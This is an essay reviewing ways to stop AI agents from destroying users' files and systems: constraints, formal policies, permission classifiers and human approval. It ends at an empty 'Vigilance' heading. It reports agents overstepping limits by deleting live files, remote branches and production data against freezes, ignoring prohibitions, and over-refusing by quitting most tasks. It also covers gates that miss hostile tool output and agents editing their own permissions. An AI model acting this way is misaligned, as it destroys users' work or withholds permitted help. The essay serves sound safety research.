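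A safer method is to make the check part of the action. A single SQL statement can check that a customer has no unarchived orders and delete the customer if so, and a sufficiently strict transaction prevents another program from adding such an order before the deletion is complete. Some cloud storage services accept a deletion only if the object still has the version number that the agent checked. An agent can also rename a directory, check its files and then delete the directory. New files saved under the old path will not end up in the renamed directory, but a program that already has a file there open can still write to that file.

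## Stating what an agent must leave alone

A don't-disturb constraint protects only a condition that someone has written down in a vocabulary that can express it. The tape constraint needs two predicates (properties a thing can have), "f is a file" and "f is on tape". Weld and Etzioni left open whether such constraints are the right way to tell an agent what counts as harm. A user worried about a thesis does not think in predicates and will probably just ask the agent not to lose anything important.

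*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) lists six reasons why people give planners incomplete goals. All six can also make a list of things to protect incomplete. The user may not foresee a side effect, may not know which terms the system has, or may misunderstand what a term covers. The vocabulary may have no term for the side effect. The model of the actions may wrongly rule out the side effect. An untrained user may also expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

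### Writing "do not lose work the user cares about"

This wish has to cover the contents of files, because a thesis that the agent has overwritten with an empty page is still a file. So let v stand for a version, meaning the contents of one file at one moment. A first attempt could be:

> dont-disturb(live(v) ∨ backed-up(v) ∨ regenerable(v) ∨ ¬owned(v))

Every version of a file that is on the disk at the start must stay there unless a copy exists elsewhere, a program can regenerate it, or nobody owns it. An edit replaces one version with another, so the agent has to save the old version first, much as a programmer commits a file to Git before changing it.

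The formula has a loophole. The agent could use `chown`, the Unix command that changes a file's owner, to assign the thesis to a system account and then delete it. Nobody would own the thesis by then, so the last part of the "or" would be true and the deletion would break no rule. The 1994 planner would treat this as a legitimate way to evade a violation, just like archiving the thesis first. To close the loophole, the predicate must refer to ownership in the reference state, which no later action can change.

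A live database needs a second constraint, because a backup does not keep a business running, as PocketOS's customers discovered. The rule could be dont-disturb(in-production(d)), where d is a database or service. Any database or service that serves customers at the start must then still serve them after every step. The rule contains no "or", so the agent has no alternative condition to satisfy instead. It also forbids a planned restart, so a user who wants one has to lift the rule first.

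A system could look up each predicate somewhere, but every source can mislead it:

| Predicate | Where a system could read it | How the answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Owned at the start | File permissions, Git's author records, a "created by" column in a database | The agent often runs under the user's account, so its own scratch files have the same owner |
| Backed up | A backup catalog with a checksum for each version, or the commits on a remote server | The copy may fail to restore, or may disappear along with the original |
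| Regenerable | Build files, package lists, `.gitignore` (the list of files Git should not track) | `.gitignore` often covers local password files as well as build output, and no program can regenerate those |
| In production | Deployment settings, labels in the cloud account, an inventory of services | Labels go out of date, and inventories omit services |

No system records whether the user cares about a file, so the formula uses ownership and irreplaceability instead. As a result, it protects hundreds of blurred photos that the user would happily lose, but not the output of a three-week simulation, which a program can regenerate. It also does not protect how files are arranged, so an agent could move all of a user's photos into one folder and undo days of sorting without violating the formula.

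### Rules files, protected paths and formal policies

Most people who write such a list today write it in prose. Coding agents load context files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 2,300 of these files. About 62 percent contained build and run commands and 68 percent described the project's architecture, but only 14.5 percent mentioned security. Developers evidently use the files to explain how a project works and seldom mention what could go wrong.

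A list of protected paths is easier for a program to apply. A rule against any change under `~/thesis` needs only one predicate, a file's location, which the system can always look up. However, location is only a rough guide to how much a file matters to the user. The rule protects every temporary file that the typesetting program leaves in the folder, but not the chapter that the user saved in Downloads.

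Formal policies can also require one tool call to come before another. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) write policies as logical formulas about the sequence of tool calls. One of their rules lets an airline's agent cancel a reservation only if an earlier call has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any of the reservation's flights. A similar rule could let an agent delete a file only if an earlier call has archived it.

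A rule about tool calls restricts their order, whereas a don't-disturb constraint restricts the state they produce. A checker can apply the rule by reading only the log, without an effect model. But whoever writes the rule has to think of every call that can destroy a file, including `mv` and any script the agent might write. With a don't-disturb constraint, whoever writes the effect models has to do that work.

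Formal policies also take a lot of labor to write. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes an earlier project on agents that handle medical records. Its researchers hand-coded enforceable versions of 23 of the 88 rules in their English policy.

### Translation by a language model

A language model can now do much of this writing. In Mondl and colleagues' system, one model reads the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy, and drafts rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. A program then checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another model judges whether the rules match the English text, and the first model revises them.

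Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many runs their rules would have blocked. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which agents tried to change a record during ordinary medical tasks. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before it writes anything. An agent in a replay cannot respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so the test does not show how much useful work the agents could still have done. Rules that blocked every change would have scored even higher. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch protections off entirely when the rules are too narrow.

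*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a translation from an English policy into formal rules, which a block rate does not separate. The translation has coverage if every relevant requirement in the English policy has a formal rule, and it is faithful if an English requirement justifies each formal rule. Mondl and colleagues have good evidence that their translation has wider coverage than the hand-coded version, but their block rates cannot establish that it is faithful.

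The rule "do not delete a file unless it is on tape" shows how translating a rule into a formula can go wrong. The correct condition is "on tape, or still a file". A translator that drops the exception produces "still a file", which forbids all deletion. One that inverts the exception produces "not on tape, or still a file", which lets the agent delete only the files that have no copy on tape. All three formulas are well-formed, so a syntax check accepts them.

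Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for such errors without needing a correct answer to compare against:

1. A model translates an English rule into logic.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates the new English text into logic again.
4. A solver, a program that can settle such questions, checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

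The test covered 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repair, the two formulas agreed for 44.7 to 67.1 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. In the best case, agreement rose to 94.7 percent after one model identified the faulty step and another redid it.

Agreement between the two formulas does not prove that a translation is faithful. If the first step drops an exception, the English in the second step will lack it too, and the formulas will match. A faithful translation can also fail the check, since the mistake may lie in a later step. One of the researchers read 25 of the first-step formulas without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 whose round trip had agreed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 whose round trip had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong, such as a limit or a qualifier. These results are encouraging,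 but the sample is small, and the qualifier may be the most important part of a rule about deletion.

The repairs failed for 26 rules. Some contained exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depended on something else. Others needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and the model substituted a different one each time. Translating "do not lose my work" would pose the same problem in a system with no predicate for "regenerable".

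Results from other fields vary widely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026) calls specification the bottleneck and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2 percent of one agent's translations of mathematical statements were valid in the proof language Lean, but only 57.7 percent were faithful. Newer models seem to do better. When an automatic grader rejected 54 translations by two later models, a review attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors.

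*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the most favorable result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules for a simulated retail agent, which were compared with hand-written ones. With either set, the agent broke no rules and completed 42 percent of its tasks. The model's rules tended to include extra checks. However, the customers in this test made only harmless requests, so it would not have revealed a difference that matters only in unusual cases.

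Some errors come from the instruction itself rather than from the translator. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules. For example, "Don't touch production" leaves unclear whether the agent may read production data, or whether a shared login service counts as production, so the system has to ask the person who wrote it.

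He and colleagues deal with both problems by having people check the rules that a model drafts. The researchers go through the policy clause by clause and write any missing rules by hand. In their tests on 207 tasks, agents working under the checked rules never violated them. Such a review is practical for an airline because a single policy covers all its customers. A laptop owner has nobody to do the review and may not be able to read the formulas.

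### Changing as little as possible

The remaining option is to give the agent no list and tell it to leave the world as it found it, apart from changes the order requires. In their 2022 paper on side effects, Klassen and McIlraith call incomplete objectives "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature". They suggest this is because planning researchers usually design each domain by hand for a specific task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. Neither this paper nor its companion on learned planning models cites *The First Law of Robotics*, which had raised the same problem in classical planning 28 years earlier.

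They define three kinds of plan, each of which must achieve the agent's own goal:

- A fluent-preserving plan changes as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal. ("Fluent" is the technical term for a fact that can change.)
- A policy-preserving plan disrupts as few as possible of the plans that others might want to follow afterwards.
- A goal-preserving plan makes as few as possible of other agents' goals unachievable.

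For the last kind, the planner needs a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal G and an agent i that could achieve it at the start. Each pair has a weight w(G, i). The score of a plan π, which should be as low as possible, is:

> score(π) = Σ w(G, i) · [agent i can no longer achieve G after π]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If all weights are 1, the score is the number of blocked goals. If each weight is the probability that agent i will be next to act and will want G, the plan with the lowest score gives the next agent the best chance of getting what it wants.

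Klassen and McIlraith illustrate the definitions with a robot truck that has to drive to a factory. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. The planner found these plans:

| What the planner minimizes | Facts changed | Animals' plans disrupted | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
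|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard planning) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Disrupted plans | – | 1 | – | 6.5 s |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimizing changed facts left four more facts as they were, but did not help the animals. Cleaning any square counts the same, whether or not an animal needs to cross it. In another test problem, the plan with the fewest changes was worse for others than the standard plan. It changed two facts instead of six, but it blocked one goal, while the standard plan blocked none. In several other problems, fewer changes did go with fewer blocked goals or disrupted plans.

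The number of changed facts also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the world. Dropping a database table with a million rows changes one fact if the vocabulary has a predicate for tables, and a million if it has one for rows. Renaming a thousand log files changes at least a thousand facts and may not matter to anyone. Weights could correct for this, but whoever sets them has to decide what matters, and the default was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

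Goals and plans are better measures. In the earlier example of the full disk, suppose the user will next want to print the paper. Deleting the paper without archiving it would block this goal, but archiving it first would not, because the user could fetch it from the tape. Deleting the archived paper would still disrupt the user's plan if they meant to open paper.tex in its usual place. A policy-preserving planner would therefore delete the dataset and the scratch files instead, provided that nobody on its list had plans for them. The tape constraint does not distinguish between deleting those files and deleting the paper after archiving it.

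Someone still has to supply the goals. Klassen and McIlraith wrote theirs by hand, and Klassen and colleagues suggest that a system could learn them from data. A list of goals may be easier to write than a list of protected conditions, since people can often say what they will want to do next week without knowing which files it requires. But if the list leaves out a goal, the planner may make that goal impossible to achieve.

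The method also assumes that the others act only after the agent has finished, and it scales poorly. When Klassen and McIlraith tripled the number of objects in one storage problem by adding irrelevant ones, the setup time alone for the goal-preserving version rose from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds, because their program writes out every combination of action and object. They expect a less naive program to do better, but a home directory can hold hundreds of thousands of files.

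In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a similar idea, relative reachability, for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The agent loses reward whenever it makes states harder to reach than they would have been from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. This distinguishes reversible from irreversible changes, which a count of facts does not. An agent can put the paper back on disk after moving it to tape, but not after destroying the only copy.

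An irreversible change can be harmless, though, as when an agent deletes a meaningless temporary file and so makes some states unreachable. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that relative reachability may penalize good side effects along with bad ones because it ignores people's preferences. They add that such methods are sensitive to the choice of baseline and require knowledge of how the environment works.

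Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a compromise by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent starts from the cautious default and builds the list as needed. It first treats every feature of uncertain importance as locked and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If there is no such plan, it asks the user which features it may change. In the full-disk example, an agent could ask about the scratch files without mentioning the photos. The user answers a few specific questions instead of having to foresee every loss, but the agent can ask only about features in its description of the world.

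### Does a capable model need to be told?

A language model can already rank a thesis as more important than a cache. It can also use a folder's name, the dates of its files and the conversation so far to estimate whether the user is likely to care about the folder. No predicate in the table above records this. On this view, formal lists were needed only because earlier planners had no common sense, and a capable model needs only the instruction.

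*LCO* (2026), by Wan, Chen and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. In its method, a model reads the task and writes three to five safety constraints before it acts, on the grounds that users cannot list them all. It then generates several candidate actions and selects among them for safety. In simulated tool-use tasks, the share of runs with unsafe behavior fell from 22 to 7 percent for GPT-4, which is now an old model and also served as the judge. One example constraint is "do not delete protected files". The model generated this rule itself, but somebody still has to mark which files are protected.

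An agent can know what matters without knowing what is on the disk. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files through Windows junctions could have done so even if it had judged their value correctly. The view also assumes that a model acts on what it understands, and studies of written instructions give reason to doubt this.

Voria and colleagues examined 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 real projects with context files. They turned the instructions in those files into small programs that check whether a commit complied. Where the programs could measure compliance, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never. The method detects only what appears in a commit, so it would miss a deleted database.

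Agents seem especially bad at following prohibitions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes a test of four coding agents on open-source projects' rules about AI-written code. Some rules add a step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code, and one agent complied in up to 77 percent of its runs when the prompt quoted the rule. Other rules require the agent to refuse the task or hand it over to a person. Without help, no agent ever did either, and agents opened the file containing the relevant policy in only 3.5 percent of these runs. Even when the prompt quoted the ban word for word, three agents never refused, and the fourth refused 10 percent of the time. More capable models did not comply more often.

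These rules demand more than a typical don't-disturb constraint. An agent can usually free disk space without deleting the thesis, but it cannot write code for a project that bans AI-written code without breaking the ban. The results are most relevant when an order conflicts with a constraint. Weld and Etzioni's ranking requires the agent to refuse such orders, but these agents almost never refused.

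Models can also stop obeying prohibitions during a long session. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models simple formatting rules during a simulated debugging session. One model obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at the fifth turn and 33 percent at the sixteenth, but it always included a required incident number. Another model showed almost no decline, and repeating the rules restored compliance. Gamage did not test rules about deletion, which a model may follow more carefully. Still, a model under a code freeze like the one on Replit has to obey a prohibition through days of conversation.

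*ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes violations caused by a missing or overly vague rule from violations of a clear one. A model's common sense can help with the first kind. Before a clean-up, the model could list the folders it plans to empty, point out those that look like personal work, and let the user correct the list. If a separate program stores the list and checks each tool call against it, the protection no longer depends on whether the model still applies the rule at the sixteenth turn.

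## Checking a tool call before it runs

When the 1994 planner found that an action would break a constraint, it could disavow the violation, confront it, evade it or refuse the action. Confronting and evading add steps to the plan, while disavowing and refusing only decide whether the action can go ahead. Language-model agents mostly rely on a gate, which checks a tool call before it runs and can allow it, block it or refer it to a person. A gate that checks one call at a time can't add steps to the plan. If a file needs archiving before the agent deletes it, the gate can block the deletion, but the model has to add the archiving step.

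### One deletion, from request to server

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes an example from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project in Git. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks, such a command goes through these steps:

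1. The harness compares the call with a list of permission rules. Tools that only read files run at once, and so do commands that the user always allows. If the user had allowed every `git push`, a deletion sent that way would run at this point.
2. The harness lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a further check, because the user can review those edits through version control. Deleting a remote branch is not such an edit.
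3. A separate language model, the classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It first gives a one-token answer, block or allow, under an instruction to err toward blocking.
4. If the first answer is "block", the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic's rules call for a block here, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.
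5. The harness returns the refusal to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it turns to the user.

If the classifier allows the call, the harness runs the command, and the Git server checks whether the agent's credentials permit the deletion.

Gates differ in how much they have to go on:

| Gate | What it examines | What it lacks |
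|---|---|---|
| Permission list | The tool's name and the text of the call | The state of the files or servers, and the user's request |
| Model-based classifier | The user's messages and the agent's calls so far | Often the results of those calls |
| Rule over the history of calls | Every earlier call, with its inputs and result | Later calls, and changes that no call reported |
| Proof about a plan | Every call on every path through the plan | Anything that the descriptions of the tools leave out |

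A permission list can only refuse a call, while a classifier can also disavow an apparent violation, because the earlier calls show what the agent created itself. Anthropic's default rules, for example, block changes to shared jobs that the agent did not create. A rule over the call history can also disavow violations. If the rule requires an archiving call before each deletion, the model can also learn from a refusal which step would evade the violation.

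Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that a persuasive explanation cannot lead it to approve a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one exception. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, the classifier receives the current Git status. This is close to the 1994 violation test, with "uncommitted work exists" as the condition under which the command does harm.

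### How often the classifiers are wrong

A classifier can let a dangerous call through (a miss) or block a legitimate one (a false block). Anthropic measured both kinds of error on its employees' work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested OpenAI's similar gate for Codex on synthetic dangerous actions and on real requests that users had approved. Independent researchers found far higher error rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 operations tasks in which the user's purpose is clear but the scope is not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later ran the same tasks on three products.

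| Test | Product | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic dangers | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Claude Code | 81% | 32% of harmless calls that reached the classifier |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

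Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate is based on 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. When dangerous calls are rare, even a gate with a low false-block rate will block many harmless ones. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, 100,000 calls would include 100 dangerous ones. At Anthropic's rates, the gate would let 17 of those run and block about 400 harmless calls.

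The ambiguous tasks explain much of the gap between the companies' figures and the independent ones. In one, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files in a range of tickets. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful person with the same information might have approved many of them.

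Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and component. On the same recorded actions, misses fell to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 percent for Qwen Code and 20 to 26 percent for Codex, and false blocks fell to 2 or 3 percent. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is strong evidence for writing constraints down. However, the researchers derived the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and sentences written by users often would not be.

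More information about the state helped the checkers only when the rule was explicit. In tests that used the same procedure with several models, the checkers missed 58 percent of out-of-scope actions under the original requests. They missed 59 percent when also given the results of earlier calls and the current attributes of each target. When the requests stated the scope, adding the same information cut misses from 9 to 1 percent. The 1994 test also requires both a constraint and a description of what the action will change.

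Stronger models did not substitute for either. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model declined every second-stage request, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

### Soteria: proving a plan before running it

He and colleagues check the whole plan before the first call. Their system, Soteria, needs a contract for each tool, consisting of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition that its result must satisfy. It also needs policy rules, such as the airline's required check for flown flights before a cancellation. Writing and checking these took the researchers a few hours for each of three benchmarks. Soteria then handles a request as follows:

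1. A language model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards determine which step comes next.
2. Soteria translates the plan and the rules into formulas for Dafny, an automated verifier. Dafny tries to prove that every call satisfies its tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys every rule.
3. If a proof fails, the model receives a diagnosis and revises the plan, up to eight times. After that, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.
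4. The agent works through the task with the flowchart as a guide. Before each call, a monitor adds the call to the log of earlier ones and blocks it if the extended log would break a rule.

For the proof, Soteria attaches a formula Σ to each step of the plan, describing everything that could be true when the agent gets there. If a guard g leads to a tool with precondition P, Dafny has to prove:

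> Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

The symbol ⇒ means "implies". After the call, Soteria adds the tool's postcondition to Σ and continues to the next step. It also numbers the calls, so it can compare two numbers to check a rule that one call must precede another.

In one example, a plan looks up reservation RES123 and cancels it if the booking is no more than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects the plan because no path includes the required check for flown flights, so the model has to add it. If a rule required an agent to archive a file before deleting it, the same process would add an archiving step, as the 1994 planner did to evade a violation. A plan could use a guard to confront a violation, for example by testing whether a folder contains junctions and removing any it finds before deleting the folder. A rule can disavow a violation by exempting files that an earlier call created, and the monitor can refuse. Soteria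 can therefore make all four responses, provided that the contracts and rules include the relevant facts.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other guardrails. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models they tested, the results were:

| Tasks | Unguarded: completed | Unguarded: completed without a violation | Soteria: completed without a violation | Cost per task, unguarded and with Soteria |
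|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

The airline and retail tasks cost more with Soteria because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The file tasks need only one plan, and the agent wasted fewer steps on them.

Soteria's agents never broke a rule, but only because its monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. Breaking a rule that nobody wrote would not be counted. He et al. also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. The completion rates are more informative. On the file tasks, which are closest to the accidents with real agents, Soteria's rate was lower than the unguarded agent's. More than half of the file tasks that the unguarded agent completed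 involved a violation, but not every violation is a loss. For instance, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it.

The monitor seems to have prevented most of the violations. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with unverified plans committed 13 violations, and agents with verified plans and reusable sub-plans committed 12. Adding the monitor to the second group reduced its violations to zero. The proof can also cover an obligation to do something later, such as reading the file back, which no gate can enforce by blocking the earlier call, and it gives the agent an alternative route after a block. The researchers did not test the monitor without verified plans, so its separate effect on the completion rate is unknown.

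Soteria normally lets the agent depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan, so it also blocks harmless calls that the plan leaves out. If the user asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, and the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup.

Both modes depend on correct contracts. If a tool's result contradicts its postcondition, Soteria halts, but the tool has already run. A contract for `volumeDelete` that omitted the backups would allow the deletion, and halting afterwards would not restore the backups.

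### POLAR: looking for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, let a gate decide by whether the agent could reverse the call. Their system uses an ontology, which here is a handwritten set of statements about what each tool changes and which tool can undo it. A second layer holds the current state of the records, which POLAR rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls the agent has made. When the agent requests a change, POLAR searches the ontology for a sequence of calls that would reverse it, and scores each step:

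| Relation in the ontology | Score | Example with files |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the call exactly | w | Renaming a file |
| The call is reversible if some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 | Deleting a file that has a backup |
| Another tool partly makes up for the call | w × (1 − loss) | Deleting results that take an hour to recompute |
| The call uses something up for good | 0 | Deleting an only copy |
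| The call affects something outside the system | 0 | Sending an email |

The weight w, at most 1, expresses how confident the ontology's author is in the entry. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. A step with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes. If the loss is 0.2, the step scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks the call.

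Kang and colleagues tested six models as simulated customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, it helped the four weaker models but made the two stronger ones do worse. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models, improved from 0.29 to 0.47. In the shop, the reward of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate most often blocked returns and exchanges there because the ontology lists them as having effects outside the system, even though customers have good reason to ask for them.

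The gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a variant that kept only exact inverses. The airline ontology contains none, so the gate blocked practically every change. This variant gained 0.087 over its baseline, while the full version gained 0.080 over its own. Blocking everything can help a weak agent that often makes wrong changes. Kang and colleagues accept that they have not shown a benefit beyond general caution, and that task reward does not measure prevented harm.

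Of the 1994 responses, POLAR fully implements only refusal. It performs the first half of an evasion by checking whether a backup exists, but if there is none, it blocks the deletion instead of arranging for a backup. It has no equivalent of disavowal because it measures only whether the agent can get back to the state just before the call. The agent's scratch file and the user's thesis therefore receive the same score if neither has a copy.

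The search takes little compute because it requires no extra model calls. Most of the effort goes into writing the ontology, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how long that takes. Errors in the ontology can also be dangerous. If whoever writes it lists a tool's inverse but forgets that the tool also sends a payment, POLAR may approve the call. In a second mode, POLAR asks the user to confirm a call it cannot reverse, but there are no reliable results for this mode yet.

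### Letting the agent quit

A model can also refuse on its own. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave agents the option to quit a task. They used 144 scenarios in which a user's harmless request leaves out something important. One language model simulated the tools and scored the results. They tested twelve models under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third instructed it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

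Merely offering the option raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The models responded very differently:

| Model | Safety without the option | Safety with the explicit instruction | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

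Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, but its helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, and every scenario was designed to be risky. The same instruction could reduce helpfulness much more in ordinary work, where most requests are safe. An agent that literally quit whenever it could not rule out negative consequences would not carry out most deletions.

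Quitting is also more drastic than the 1994 planner's refusal, which rejected one action and let the planner look for another. The coding agents' gates are more like that refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial, Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases.

### Who may lift a constraint

In the 1994 ranking, a don't-disturb constraint overrides an order, and an order overrides a restore constraint. The rank depends on the kind of rule, not on who gave it. Companies that train language models rank instructions largely by their source. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command with OpenAI at the top, then the developer of an application, then the user. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, which are defaults. For vague orders, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about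 the user's intent, to ask where appropriate and to control side effects. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026, and according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

Anthropic's constitution, which explains how its Claude models should behave and why, includes a few hard constraints that neither developers nor users can lift, such as a ban on helping create weapons capable of mass casualties. A model can always satisfy all of them by refusing, just as an agent can satisfy every don't-disturb constraint by doing nothing.

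These top-level rules concern catastrophes and do not protect a particular user's files. If a user tells the agent on Monday never to delete unarchived files and on Tuesday to empty the drafts folder, ranking the instructions by source does not settle the conflict, because both come from the same person. Weld and Etzioni's agent would archive the files first or refuse, but Codex's reviewer may approve a risky action because the user explicitly requested it.

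Each approach suits a different kind of order. A user who says "Free some disk space" has not shown that they are willing to lose their thesis, so the agent should follow the constraint. A user who says "Delete the thesis, I have a copy at home" is deliberately making an exception, and would soon tire of an agent that refused. A sensible rule might be that an order overrides a constraint only if it names what the agent will destroy.

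Classifiers have trouble judging whether the user has authorized an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Codex's reviewer makes a different mistake. It rates authorization and risk separately, and in one run by Yang and colleagues it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Under a strict ranking, it would have blocked all 76.

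It is safer to lift constraints outside the conversation. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own rules of this kind, which hold even if an employee asks for an exception.

The settings also need protection, because an agent that can edit them can remove its own constraints. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user can select a permission mode with a command-line flag or in personal settings, but a settings file inside a project cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses all checks. Anthropic's default rules also block the agent from changing its own permissions.

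### Approval by people

A person knows better than any classifier which files matter, but pays less attention with each permission prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of whole plans.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they worked in a test environment, where their own data wasn't at risk. The classifier probably did so much better here than on the ambiguous tasks because the commands were obviously dangerous.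 Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

People might consider each approval request more carefully if they received fewer. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, so only three reached a person. The system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives the permitted operations from the wording of the user's request and consults the user when the request leaves a detail open. In a test with 100 tasks, it needed to do so for 29.

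### Vigilance

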